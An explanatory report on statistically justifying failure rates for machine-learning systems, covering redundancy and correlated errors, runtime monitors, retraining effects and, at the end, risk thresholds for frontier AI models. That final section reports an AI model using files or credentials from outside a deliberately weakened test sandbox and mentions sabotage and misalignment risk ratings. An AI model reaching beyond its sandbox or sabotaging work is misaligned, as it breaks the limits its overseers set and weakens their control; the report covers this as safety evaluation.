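Suppose the simulator has no pedestrians with umbrellas, and in real driving such a pedestrian causes a dangerous miss once every million hours. The car could then complete 3×10⁸ simulated hours without a failure and still have a real failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, a hundred times the limit of 10⁻⁸ that the simulation appears to support. To claim 10⁻⁸, engineers would need to show that everything missing from the simulator adds less than 10⁻⁸, which they can't learn from the simulator. Measuring that contribution directly would take as many hours of real driving as the simulation was meant to replace.

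Simulation is more useful for conditions engineers already know to be difficult. If they could establish that the sign detector misses signs only in low sun, and that low sun affects one encounter in a hundred, its budget of 2×10⁻⁴ would allow it to miss 2 percent of signs in those conditions. They could test that with 150 low-sun encounters. This would require much less testing, but it depends on the detector missing no signs in other light, which is harder to prove than the 2 percent.

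### Why a pass rate is not enough

A test result is therefore only as good as the reasons for thinking that the test covered what matters. Burton (2022), of Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, bases the safety argument on this point in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*. Burton accepts that the aim is to keep the probability of failure below a set limit, but nobody can completely describe the operational profile of a task as complex as driving, so any measured failure rate is only an estimate of the real one. It can be a poor estimate because neural networks are more likely to fail on some inputs than on others.

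Burton instead traces how a failure comes about. A gap in the training data leaves the network with a weakness, a particular input exposes it, the network gives a wrong answer, and later processing fails to catch the error. Developers can investigate each step separately. In the umbrella example, they would look for umbrellas in the training data, test the network on people holding them, and check whether the tracking software recovers pedestrians the network misses. Evidence about these steps can make a measured pass rate more believable, because it gives developers reason to expect the same kinds of failure on the road as in testing.

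This fits well with conservative Bayesian inference, which needs a justified belief from outside the test. Burton's evidence could supply that belief, but an assessor would still have to decide whether it justifies 80 or 95 percent confidence, a difference of 8,700 encounters for the sign detector. Requiring a team to explain its failures also partly answers the earlier complaint that a budget discourages repairs, because the team will find it harder to leave a known pattern uncorrected.

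### Which budgets are testable

Collecting the 15,000 sign encounters is feasible. An airline could record its normal flights with the detector switched on but disconnected from the cockpit, and 50 aircraft flying three times a day would make the 7,500 flights in 50 days. Limits between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ per demand are generally testable this way, as long as the demands are common and someone can determine the right answer afterwards.

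For hourly rates, the size of the fleet matters most. A thousand cars that each drive ten hours a day accumulate 10,000 hours daily. If no failures occurred, the company could demonstrate a rate below 10⁻⁴ per hour in three days, 10⁻⁵ in a month and 10⁻⁶ in ten months. A limit of 10⁻⁷ would take eight years, during which the company would almost certainly want to change the software. The invented pedestrian requirement of 5×10⁻⁷ per critical encounter would take 6 million encounters, or about ten months of driving, which is near the limit of what is practical for this fleet. These times are optimistic, because a thousand cars in one city on one rainy day do not provide a thousand independent trials.

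Testing also has to be safe before the failure rate is known. A company cannot ethically let its cars drive a million hours unsupervised to find out whether they kill someone every million hours. It needs to use a safety driver or a guard, or run the network without letting it control the car.

Direct testing cannot establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁹ per hour for a network before release, and none of the methods for getting more from limited evidence is enough to make up the difference. Engineers can still reach a small figure by multiplying larger ones, as with the warehouse cart and its guard, if the two fail independently. Testing the cart's limit of 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour directly would take 3 million hours. At 97.5 percent confidence for each part, testing the network to 10⁻² errors per hour takes about 370 hours, and testing the guard to 10⁻⁴ failures per demand takes about 37,000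 demands.

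## Whether redundant networks fail independently

The warehouse cart's accident rate is low partly because its guard is much simpler than the network it watches. Where no simple guard exists, designers may add a second network instead. Suppose two networks look for pedestrians, the car brakes if either detects one, and each misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million:

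10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

If the two networks failed independently, they would also need less testing, as the cart and its guard do. Testers would need about 3,700 encounters without a miss by either network, instead of 3 million in which the networks never both miss the same encounter.

Now suppose the networks share 5 percent of their misses, perhaps because someone in dark clothes in front of a dark wall defeats both. The joint rate becomes

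0.05 × 10⁻³ + (0.95 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 5×10⁻⁵

which is about fifty times worse. Reliability engineers call the shared portion the beta factor, and IEC 61508 includes a scoring method for estimating it in redundant hardware. If the same pedestrians also defeat a third network, adding it barely changes the result.

### Why separately written programs fail together

Two programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee explained why in 1985. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on input x, so that θ measures how difficult the input is. Two separately written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs met in use, this gives

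P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the result under independence. The variance measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose one input in 100 is hard, and any team's program has a 10 percent chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the others. A single program then fails on one input in 1,000, but two programs fail together on one in 10,000, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. For the same reason, a network's failures on successive images of a badly lit runway sign tend to occur together.

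In this model, designers can at best achieve independence, because a variance is never negative. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods, so an input can be hard for one team and easy for the other. Their version replaces the variance with a covariance, which can be negative. If a camera fails mainly in low sun and a radar mainly near metal barriers, the two could fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Using different methods can therefore reduce joint failures more than using separate teams alone.

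Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification for a simple missile-defence problem. The researchers ran each program on a million inputs. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independence would predict. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs. Redundancy would still have helped, since most failures affected only one program.

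### Measured correlation between networks

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated…*, measured how often neural networks err together. They used the correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always coincide. If two networks each fail with probability p,

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

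For small p, the correlation plays almost the same role as the beta factor.

They trained small networks to classify small photographs and handwritten letters and digits, and varied what the networks had in common. The table's last column applies their correlations to two networks that each fail once in 1,000 demands.

| What differs between the networks | Measured correlation | Joint failure probability |
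|---|---|---|
| Neither data, architecture nor type of starting weights | 0.71–0.73 | 7×10⁻⁴ |
| Architecture, type of starting weights, or both | 0.71–0.74 | 7×10⁻⁴ |
| Training data, with or without the other two | 0.57–0.66 | 6×10⁻⁴ |
| Errors, through a training penalty for sharing them | about 0.5 | 5×10⁻⁴ |
| Angle from which each network views the object | about 0.25 | 2.5×10⁻⁴ |
| Independent failures, for comparison | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |

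Even with different views, the two networks fail together only a quarter as often as a single network fails, compared with a thousandth as often if their failures were independent.

Separate training data helped less than the table suggests, because the networks trained this way were also less accurate. For the letters, average accuracy fell from 91.2 to 89.6 percent when everything differed. With these accuracies and correlations, the formula gives a joint failure rate of about 6.5 percent in both cases. For the photographs, the joint rate rises from about 22 to 26 percent.

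The penalty for shared errors raised the combined accuracy of two networks on the letters by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5 percent. A much stronger penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91 to about 72 percent.

Giving each network a different view of the same object helped most to reduce shared failures. Gottschalk and colleagues showed each of five networks the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle. Each network was wrong about a quarter of the time, but all five were wrong on only 3 percent of the digits, compared with about 0.1 percent if their errors had been independent. When five networks received the same image of a letter, each was wrong 8 percent of the time and all five were wrong on 4 percent of the letters. With independent errors, all five would have been wrong on about three letters in a million.

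The networks' errors coincided almost perfectly on the images where they were most confident, and the correlation fell to about 0.25 only where they were least confident. Some of the confident errors may come from wrong labels in the test data, which would make every good network appear to fail on those images, so anyone measuring dependence should check the labels first.

These networks were small and often wrong, so the exact correlations may not apply to a detector that misses one pedestrian in 1,000. The experiments also did not include different types of sensors, such as a camera and a radar, which might share fewer errors.

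Large language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one set of benchmark results, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. Replacing one model with a better one may therefore reduce the number of errors but make those that remain harder to detect by comparison with a second model.

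That measure differs from the correlation in the formula because it leaves out how often both models are wrong. It matters for a system that compares answers, since two models that make different mistakes will disagree, and the system can detect that. Two yes-or-no detectors that are both wrong always give the same answer, such as "no pedestrian", so comparing their answers doesn't reveal the error.

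### Obstacle detection for freight trains

The independence assumption strongly affects a worked railway example. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains*, consider unstaffed freight trains on the open network. The danger is that the detection system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. They set a limit of 10⁻⁷ such failures per hour, the upper end of SIL 3, because a freight train endangers fewer people than a passenger train. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) develop the method further in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*.

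The basic module has two channels, each with its own camera, processor and power supply. One uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. A voter reports an obstacle if either channel does, and raises an error if they keep disagreeing.

To estimate how often the network misses obstacles, Peleska and colleagues group images that it treats alike into classes. They then adapt the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many random draws it takes to collect every kind of coupon. With 50 equally common classes, for example, it takes about 225 images on average to see every class at least once. Testers suppose that they have overlooked a class of obstacles that the network misses, and calculate how many more images they would need to find it. If the extra images don't reveal one, they conclude that any such class is probably rarer than they supposed. The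 researchers add the probability that such a class could still have to the network's estimated error rate.

Gleirscher and colleagues present this as an alternative to very large random samples, but the rule of three still applies. To be 95 percent sure of finding a class that makes up one image in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent images. Testers can use the classes to see which kinds of obstacle the tests have covered, but the classes do not make a rare kind easier to find.

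The next step is to test whether the channels are independent. For each image, an algorithm identifies the pixels that led each channel to its answer. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two pixel patterns are related. If they are, the developers retrain or redesign the network.

This test is a weak basis for multiplying failure probabilities. Two channels could use different parts of an image and still both miss a snow-covered obstacle. When both channels work well, their pixel patterns should be related, because both should be using the pixels that show the obstacle. The test may also find no association because it used too few images.

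The researchers then model the module as a Markov chain, a set of states with a rate for each transition between them. The states follow an image through the camera, the image processing, the communication link and the voter, each of which can fail. A model checker, a program that examines every possible path, calculates the probability that an obstacle is present but the module neither reports it nor raises an error. If each channel misses 4 percent of obstacles, this probability is 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016, because hardware faults contribute almost nothing.

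The train meets an obstacle or a degraded image twice a day, so one module's hazard rate is

(2 ÷ 24) × 0.0016 ≈ 1.3×10⁻⁴ per hour

The earlier paper gives 6×10⁻⁵, which does not match its own inputs, and Peleska and colleagues give the corrected figure. Either is far above the limit. The researchers therefore combine three modules and stop the train unless all three agree. The hazard rate is then

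(2 ÷ 24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4×10⁻¹⁰ per hour

or about 300 times better than the limit. Two modules would give 2.1×10⁻⁷, just above it. The conclusion that cameras alone can meet the SIL 3 limit rests on these assumptions:

- The two channels in each module miss obstacles independently, and so do the three modules.
- At least one channel recognises fog, snow or a sandstorm and raises an error.
- Each channel misses no more than 4 percent of obstacles, a figure within the range the researchers consider realistic.
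- Obstacles and degraded images together occur no more than twice a day.
- The conventional hardware and software, including the voter, meet SIL 4 and have no remaining design faults that matter.
- The test images are independent and represent the obstacles that trains meet.
- The train travels at no more than 120 km/h, since the researchers found no reliable failure figures for higher speeds.
- Future railway standards accept 10⁻⁷ per hour as the limit.

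Whether the modules fail independently matters most. At two encounters a day, all three modules can miss the same obstacle no more than about once in 830,000 encounters if the system is to meet the limit. If all three shared 5 percent of their misses, the hazard rate would be about 6.7×10⁻⁶ per hour, 67 times the limit. To meet the limit, they could share no more than about one miss in 1,300.

Evidence for independence is still missing. No public collection of railway-obstacle images existed when Peleska and colleagues wrote, so they tried their method for finding image classes on handwritten digits. Because the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, they turn to newer standards, UL 4600 and ISO 21448, which let them account for errors due to imperfect training.

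### Mobileye's separate perception systems

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, uses different kinds of sensors to make failures more independent. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) presents the company's argument. The target is at most 10⁻⁹ accidents an hour for which the automated car is to blame. Showing directly that perception meets this target would take over a billion hours of driving, or a year of recordings from 3.3 million cars.

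The proposed car has three subsystems that use different technologies, and it follows the majority. It makes a dangerous mistake only when at least two subsystems do. The paper allows for some dependence by assuming that two subsystems fail together at most c times as often as independence predicts. If each overlooks a real danger with probability at most p, and reports a false one with probability at most p, then

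P(dangerous mistake) ≤ 6cp²

because there are three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of mistake. Each subsystem then needs roughly 10⁵ test examples instead of 10⁹.

The saving depends on c staying small. For two subsystems with the same failure probability p, c is about 1 + ρ/p. At p = 10⁻⁵, a correlation of only ρ = 0.01 makes c about 1,000 and raises the bound from 6×10⁻¹⁰ to 6×10⁻⁷. As the subsystems become more reliable, their correlation has to be weaker for the argument to work.

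The paper gives good physical reasons to expect fewer shared failures, and so a small c, but these reasons don't provide a value for c. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, and metal objects can cause radar errors without affecting cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it tends to make cameras miss objects and lidar detect ones that aren't there.

Mobileye later described two complete subsystems, one with cameras and the other with radar and lidar. In *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, estimates that American drivers have an accident with injuries about once in 50,000 hours. If robotaxis were ten times safer than American drivers, a fleet of 100,000 driving five hours a day each would have one such accident daily. Shashua therefore wants them to be 1,000 times safer than American drivers, with one such accident in 50 million hours.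 Spencer (2021), in *Intel outlines AV limits of perception*, reports that Shashua reached the same 50,000 hours from different assumptions. He counted all crashes, attributed half to the driver and doubled the average speed to 20 miles an hour.

Shashua compares the two subsystems to an iPhone and an Android phone in the same pocket, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* says this independence reduces the validation data needed to tens of thousands of hours for each subsystem, from hundreds of millions for a system that combines all its sensor data first. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) similarly compares two independent channels, each with 10⁴ hours between failures, to a single channel with 10⁸ hours.

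Multiplying hourly failure rates in this way is risky even if the subsystems are independent, because the result depends on how often the car has a critical encounter. If each subsystem fails λ times an hour and the car has D critical encounters an hour, both fail together λ²/D times an hour. With λ at 10⁻⁴ and one encounter an hour, the joint rate is 10⁻⁸ per hour, which matches the product of the hourly rates. With one encounter every 50 hours, each subsystem fails in one encounter out of 200, and the joint rate is 5×10⁻⁷ per hour, fifty times higher.

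Critics have mainly attacked the independence assumption. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, found it "hard to believe" that lidar and radar failures would be as independent as the argument assumes, and said someone would have to demonstrate it, according to an article carried by MacSurfer. A Forbes article reposted by smartlab.news objects that two systems that each fail once in 10,000 miles will together fail far more often than once in 100 million miles. It also notes that both systems feed a single planner, the software that chooses the car's path. An error in the planner would affect the car even if the sensors failed independently.

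False alarms are also harder to control with two subsystems than with three. If the car brakes whenever either one reports an object, it makes the needless stops caused by both, whereas a majority vote among three would prevent many of them. Slides from Mobileye describe another arrangement, in which a "guardian" checks the primary system's answer and switches to a fallback if it seems wrong. Again, two of the three parts must fail to cause an error, and the calculated benefit holds only if they fail independently.

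### Measuring dependence for a failure budget

Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much dependence between subsystems would cost a car maker. In their most favourable case, an automated car should be ten times safer than human drivers in Germany, and perception is allowed half of the permitted risk. A direct test would need 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent subsystems would reduce that to about 52 million, which would cost about €40 million to label at the lowest price they considered. With a correlation of 0.01 between the subsystems, the test would need about 37 billion images and labelling would cost nearly €29 billion.

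Proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system. The two pedestrian detectors can reach a joint failure rate near 10⁻⁶ only if their correlation is no more than about 10⁻³. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, testers need about 2.7 million encounters to show that the correlation is that low, even if it is actually zero, compared with 3 million to test the whole system directly.

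Checking whether the second network catches what the first one misses doesn't save many encounters either. Suppose the joint budget is 5×10⁻⁵ and the first network misses one pedestrian in 1,000. The second network may then miss at most 5 percent of the pedestrians the first one misses. To show this, testers would have to collect 59 misses by the first network and find that the second caught every one of those pedestrians. That takes about 59,000 encounters, while a direct test takes 60,000.

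It is much easier to show that two networks are dependent than to show that they are independent. The testers can concentrate on conditions likely to affect both, such as low sun or dirty lenses. If network B also misses six of the first 30 pedestrians missed by network A, they know within a few days of testing that they can't multiply the two miss rates. But a good result in these conditions would not rule out shared failures in other conditions.

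Recording every disagreement between the networks in normal driving takes little effort and shows which pedestrians one network missed and the other found, but not which ones both missed. Ecologists compare two rounds of trapping to estimate how many animals they never caught. Engineers could estimate joint misses in a similar way, but the simplest version of that method assumes that the networks' misses are independent, so engineers need another source of information, such as a safety driver's interventions or a human review of randomly chosen recordings.

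For a moderate failure budget, the developers can count joint misses directly instead of assuming that the networks fail independently. If they find ten joint misses in 300,000 representative, independent encounters, the joint miss rate is below about 5.7×10⁻⁵ with 95 percent confidence. The fault tree should then use that figure for a single entry, "both networks miss the pedestrian", instead of joining two separate misses with an "and" gate.

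## Whether a measured failure rate holds in use

The pedestrian detector's failure rate differed between the two cities, and the mix of inputs can also change over time in one place. If an airline tests its runway-sign detector only between April and September, the detector may miss signs far more often in December, when the sun is low for much of the day.

A list of permitted conditions does not solve this problem, because low sun may well be on the list. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) therefore defines a car's operating domain by which situations it can meet and how often it meets each one. In the paper's example, a car drives in the same city all year. Difficult situations make up 14 percent of those it meets in autumn and winter and 9 percent in spring and summer, so a failure rate measured in summer would probably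 be too low for winter.

Inputs from outside the domain can do more damage. Suppose a network fails on 1 input in 10,000 inside its domain and 1 in 10 outside it, and 0.5 percent of its inputs come from outside without anyone noticing. Its overall failure rate is

0.995 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.005 × 10⁻¹ ≈ 6×10⁻⁴

or six times the measured rate. Improving the network inside its domain would hardly help, because five sixths of the failures happen outside. If a monitor caught 90 percent of the outside inputs and the system then handled them safely, the rate would fall to about 1.5×10⁻⁴, or 1.5 times the measured one.

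### Groups at higher risk than the average

A system can also meet a limit on total deaths while putting one group at much higher risk. Koopman (2023) imagines automated cars that reduce total deaths while schoolchildren crossing the road face ten times their present risk.

The same can happen with a budget for missed pedestrians. Suppose a network misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 overall but 1 in 100 of those in wheelchairs, who make up 1 pedestrian in 500. Wheelchair users are missed at a hundred times the average rate but account for only a fifth of the misses. A test with 30,000 pedestrians, enough to support the overall figure, would include about 60 wheelchair users, and the network would more likely than not detect them all. A separate limit for wheelchair users would force the developers to look for the problem, but somebody would first have to think of that group.

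### Combining test results with evidence from operation

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, put several of these effects into one equation. They work at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Germany. Their example is a network that looks for stop signs on German public roads and may miss no more than 0.2 percent of them without a warning. In simpler notation, the probability P of such a miss satisfies

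P ≤ f(1 − s − d) + s(1 − g)

where

- f is an upper bound on the miss rate inside the domain, which developers calculate from test results at 99.99 percent confidence;
- s is the share of cases outside the domain, for example because the car has crossed into France or Germany has redesigned its signs;
- d is the share of misses inside the domain that the system detects as they happen;
- g is the share of cases outside the domain that it detects.

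(Strictly, the first bracket should be (1 − s)(1 − d), but with the figures below the difference is negligible.)

The equation counts every undetected case outside the domain as a failure, because nobody can test a representative sample of everything a network was not designed for. Under that rule, the failure rate in the earlier example would be 51 times the measured rate instead of six times.

The system can detect its own misses by estimating how uncertain the network is about the current image. If the uncertainty is too high, the system marks the answer as doubtful, and the car can slow down, ask the driver to take over or switch to a simpler method. A test with 100,000 stop signs and a miss rate near the target produces about 200 misses. If the system marks 85 of them as doubtful, the measured share is 42.5 percent, but Kläs and colleagues set d, the share of misses detected, at a cautious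 30 percent.

They estimate s at 0.05 percent from fleet records and expert judgement. Half of those cases are cars outside Germany, and satellite positioning detects 99 percent of these, so g is 49.5 percent. The table shows how the highest acceptable f changes as each effect is added to the calculation.

| Effect added | Highest acceptable f |
|---|---|
| None, test results only | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of cases lie outside the domain | 0.15% |
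| The system detects 30% of misses | 0.21% |
| It detects 49.5% of cases outside the domain | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of test images have wrong labels | 0.15% |

The last row allows for wrong labels that hide real misses. Based on test results alone, the network has to miss fewer than 149 of the 100,000 signs. Allowing for wrong labels lowers the limit to fewer than 64, so correcting the test labels could help a team as much as improving its network.

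The least certain figure is s, which also grows as streets and signs change. If s reached 0.2 percent and the system detected none of those cases, even a perfect network would miss the target. A safety case that uses this equation therefore needs an expiry date, or at least regular new estimates of s.

Kläs and colleagues do not assign a number to more advanced detectors of unfamiliar images. Developers can measure how often such a detector rejects familiar images, but not how often it misses unfamiliar ones, because they have no representative sample of those. They can still use the detector as a last line of defence and leave it out of the calculation. The 90 percent figure for the monitor in the earlier example would be easy to justify if the monitor checked the car's location, but very hard if it had to recognise unfamiliar images.

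### Monitors in recent tests

The equation also leaves out needless warnings, so a monitor that marked every image as doubtful would look perfect. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) measured both missed failures and needless warnings in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They tested three monitors on a small network that finds the runway during a landing. The first checks that the aircraft's position and angle are within the intended range. The second looks for images with unusual brightness, saturation or detail, and the third looks for unusual signals inside the network.

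The network made an error on about 20 percent of 2,212 simulated images, by a strict standard that counts a badly placed outline as an error. The percentages in this table follow from the study's results.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 20.5% | 23% |
| Image appearance | 19.1% | 20% |
| Signals inside the network | 10.6% | 20% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% |

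A monitor that rejected images at random would have the same figure in both columns. The first two monitors were barely better than chance, while the third, which used information from inside the network, was clearly better. With all three in use, the network was still wrong on about 18 percent of the images they accepted. The comparison puts the position monitor at a slight disadvantage because it has to reject images from outside the domain even when the network's output is correct.

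The appearance monitor did poorly because unfamiliar images are not always difficult, and networks also fail on familiar ones. Its results on deliberately damaged images depended on the type of damage. When Dario and colleagues added mild random noise, it caught every error, but only by rejecting almost every image. With a medium level of frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 39 percent of the images, and the monitor caught fewer than a sixth of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that systems with such monitors would not be available often enough for safety-critical use.

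Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, had more success with a monitor that predicts when a detector will miss a person by comparing the detector's internal signals with those of a large general-purpose vision network. On ordinary photographs, with the false-alarm rate set at 5 percent, the detector found 64.3 percent of the people in all images and 84.5 percent of those in images the monitor accepted. Across six unfamiliar kinds of image, the share found in accepted images averaged only 34.2 percent, but that average includes cartoons and tattoos. The relevant figure for a car maker is the 71.4 percent found in rain, snow and fog, where the detector still missed more than a quarter of the people in images the monitor had accepted.

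### What an update does to a guard

Developers often respond to misses by retraining the network, which can undermine the evidence for the guard as well as for the network. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) found this effect in a driving simulator in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. They saved a driving network at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios. They then repeated the runs with a conventional lidar guard that could brake before a crash.

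In heavier traffic, the last version alone crashed 26 percent less often per kilometre than the second version, but when both had the guard, it crashed 18 percent more often. The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the guard could prevent, so the guard could prevent a smaller share of those that remained. An engineer who combined the last version's crash rate with the guard's old success rate would have underestimated the accident rate by 39 percent, averaged over all traffic levels.

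The simulated car crashed every few kilometres even with its guard, far more often than any real product, so the experiment does not show how common this effect is, only that engineers cannot assume it is absent. The warehouse cart's guard failed on 1 demand in 10,000, but that figure applied to the dangerous errors of one network. If the company retrained the network, it would have to test the cart and its guard together again.

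### Carrying evidence over to a new version

An update normally restarts the count of failure-free trials, as Daniels and Tudor pointed out. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, offer a way to keep some of the earlier evidence. The assessor must state a confidence φ that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, however safe the old one was. If the old version has a very long record without failures, the assessor can use the earlier formula for conservative Bayesian inference, with φ in place of the prior confidence θ. For the runway-sign detector, an assessor who is 90 percent sure that an update did not make it less safe would need about 4,200 new encounters instead of 15,000. With no new encounters, the assessor's confidence in the new version cannot exceed φ, even if the old version never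 failed in a billion encounters.

The words "however safe the old one was" are essential. If the assessor believes only that new versions are usually safer than old ones, then in the worst case the exceptions are all updates to an excellent old version. More good evidence about the old version then makes it more likely that this update is an exception, so confidence in the new version can fall.

Engineers can meet the stronger condition by adding an independent guard that can prevent accidents but not cause them, since the new system then fails only where the old one did. It is much harder to show that retraining meets the condition, because retraining can change the network's answer on any input.

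Some evidence can also remain useful after a change of season. In the winter and summer example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. A thousand failure-free situations in winter then count as much as about 120 in summer, and the benefit levels off as winter evidence accumulates. They leave software updates to future work.

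### Expanding a fleet in stages

A company could also make a more modest claim, that its cars will probably have no accident in the next few months. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much further a fleet can drive before the chance of an accident exceeds a chosen level. If engineers were 92 percent sure at the start that the system had no dangerous fault, and want 95 percent confidence in accident-free driving, the fleet can drive about five times the distance it has already covered. If they were 82 percent sure, it can drive the same distance again, and if they were 50 percent sure, it can drive a fifth of that distance.

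A fleet of constant size that has driven for two months without an accident could therefore continue for another ten. If the company adds cars at a steady rate, the total distance grows with the square of time, and one accident-free year supports

√(5 + 1) − 1 ≈ 1.45

further years. The company can extend that period by adding cars more slowly.

Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to have much confidence that a complex driving network has no dangerous faults, an assumption that better suits a simple guard. Engineers can instead start from a belief that the network's failure probability is very low, but the shortcut then holds only for a short initial period. The calculation also assumes that the car and its use stay the same, and a single early accident destroys the confidence completely. Repairing the fault may not restore it, because repeated repairs to a learned system could make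 its failure rate rise and fall without lasting improvement.

### Tracking the budget in service

EASA expects developers to prepare for such changes before a system enters service. They must choose which data to record, and they must set metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods. The data should reveal near misses, gradual losses of safety margin and any shift in the inputs, in enough detail to find the cause. Developers can then repeat the original safety analysis with figures from service. If this reveals an unsafe condition in an aircraft, existing rules provide for an investigation, a required action and a deadline.

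EASA leaves the thresholds to the applicant. For the runway-sign system, 50 aircraft each making three flights a day would meet about 27,000 signs in 90 days, and at the budgeted rate of 2×10⁻⁴ the system would miss an average of 5.4 of them. The airline could set its threshold at ten misses. A system that exactly met its budget would reach ten in about 5 percent of such periods, while one with three times the permitted miss rate would do so in about 96 percent. At ten misses, the airline would tell pilots not to rely on the warning until the developers had found the cause. It should commit to this response in advance, because it would be tempted to raise the threshold later.

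One or two misses could still require action if they revealed a pattern, such as a faded sign that every aircraft misses. Some researchers would give any breach of a safety indicator heavy weight. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes a calculation in which confidence in a safety claim rises slowly without breaches and drops immediately when one occurs.

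Counting deaths would reveal too late that a fleet had exceeded its failure budget. At the EU's indicative rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would take almost three years to reach one expected death. If the cars were ten times as dangerous, the first death would come after about 100 days on average. Even then, the company could not be sure that the fleet had exceeded its budget, because a fleet at the indicative rate would have a death in its first 100 days about 10 percent of the time.

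*How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* points out that each software update can make past data less useful for predicting future performance. If the company updated its software every month, each version would drive about 300,000 hours. At ten times the permitted death rate, about three in four versions would cause no deaths before being replaced.

Companies therefore have to track more frequent events, such as near misses, hard braking and interventions by a guard. These give an earlier warning only if they rise and fall with severe accidents. In Terrosi and colleagues' simulation, the guard intervened less often after the network was retrained, but the car crashed more often.

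## Numerical risk limits proposed for frontier models

Each network discussed so far has a known task. A frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest current capability, may write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer by itself. Its developer therefore cannot start from one hazardous event, such as a missed runway sign, and work back to a permitted error rate. Some of the harms that worry regulators most, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help, also have little or no history from which to estimate a rate.

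### Capability thresholds

The leading developers base their release decisions on capability thresholds. If a model shows a specified ability in testing, the company has to add stronger safeguards, such as better security against theft or filters on the model's answers. Meta's framework ties the thresholds directly to release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Meta may release a model that gives no significant help with a catastrophic attack, holds back one that gives significant help, and stops developing one that can uniquely enable a complete attack.

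The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that the industry prefers this method because capabilities are currently easier to measure than risk. The Forum, an industry body, accepts that capability measurements may not account for how people would use a system after release.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the capability thresholds that developers set for cyberattacks. None of those it lists gives an explicit probability of harm. One of OpenAI's covers a model that can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Amazon's covers a model that would help a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. The AI company Magic comes closest to giving a probability. Part of its threshold is that a talented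 computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing would have "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure, but Magic does not put a figure on that chance.

xAI does have numerical thresholds for biological and chemical risks, which limit how often its models answer dangerous questions. An answer rate resembles a miss rate per image. It measures the model in a test and does not show how often anybody would come to harm.

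### Describing the remaining risk in words

Developers usually use words, not numbers, to describe the risk that remains after safeguards. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic rated the model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. Anthropic also tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5. A rate measured in a weakened sandbox cannot simply be converted into a rate of harm in use.

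Verbal ratings also make changes hard to interpret. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by the model "very low but not negligible". Anthropic later raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the September 2026 documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Outsiders cannot tell from the two ratings whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

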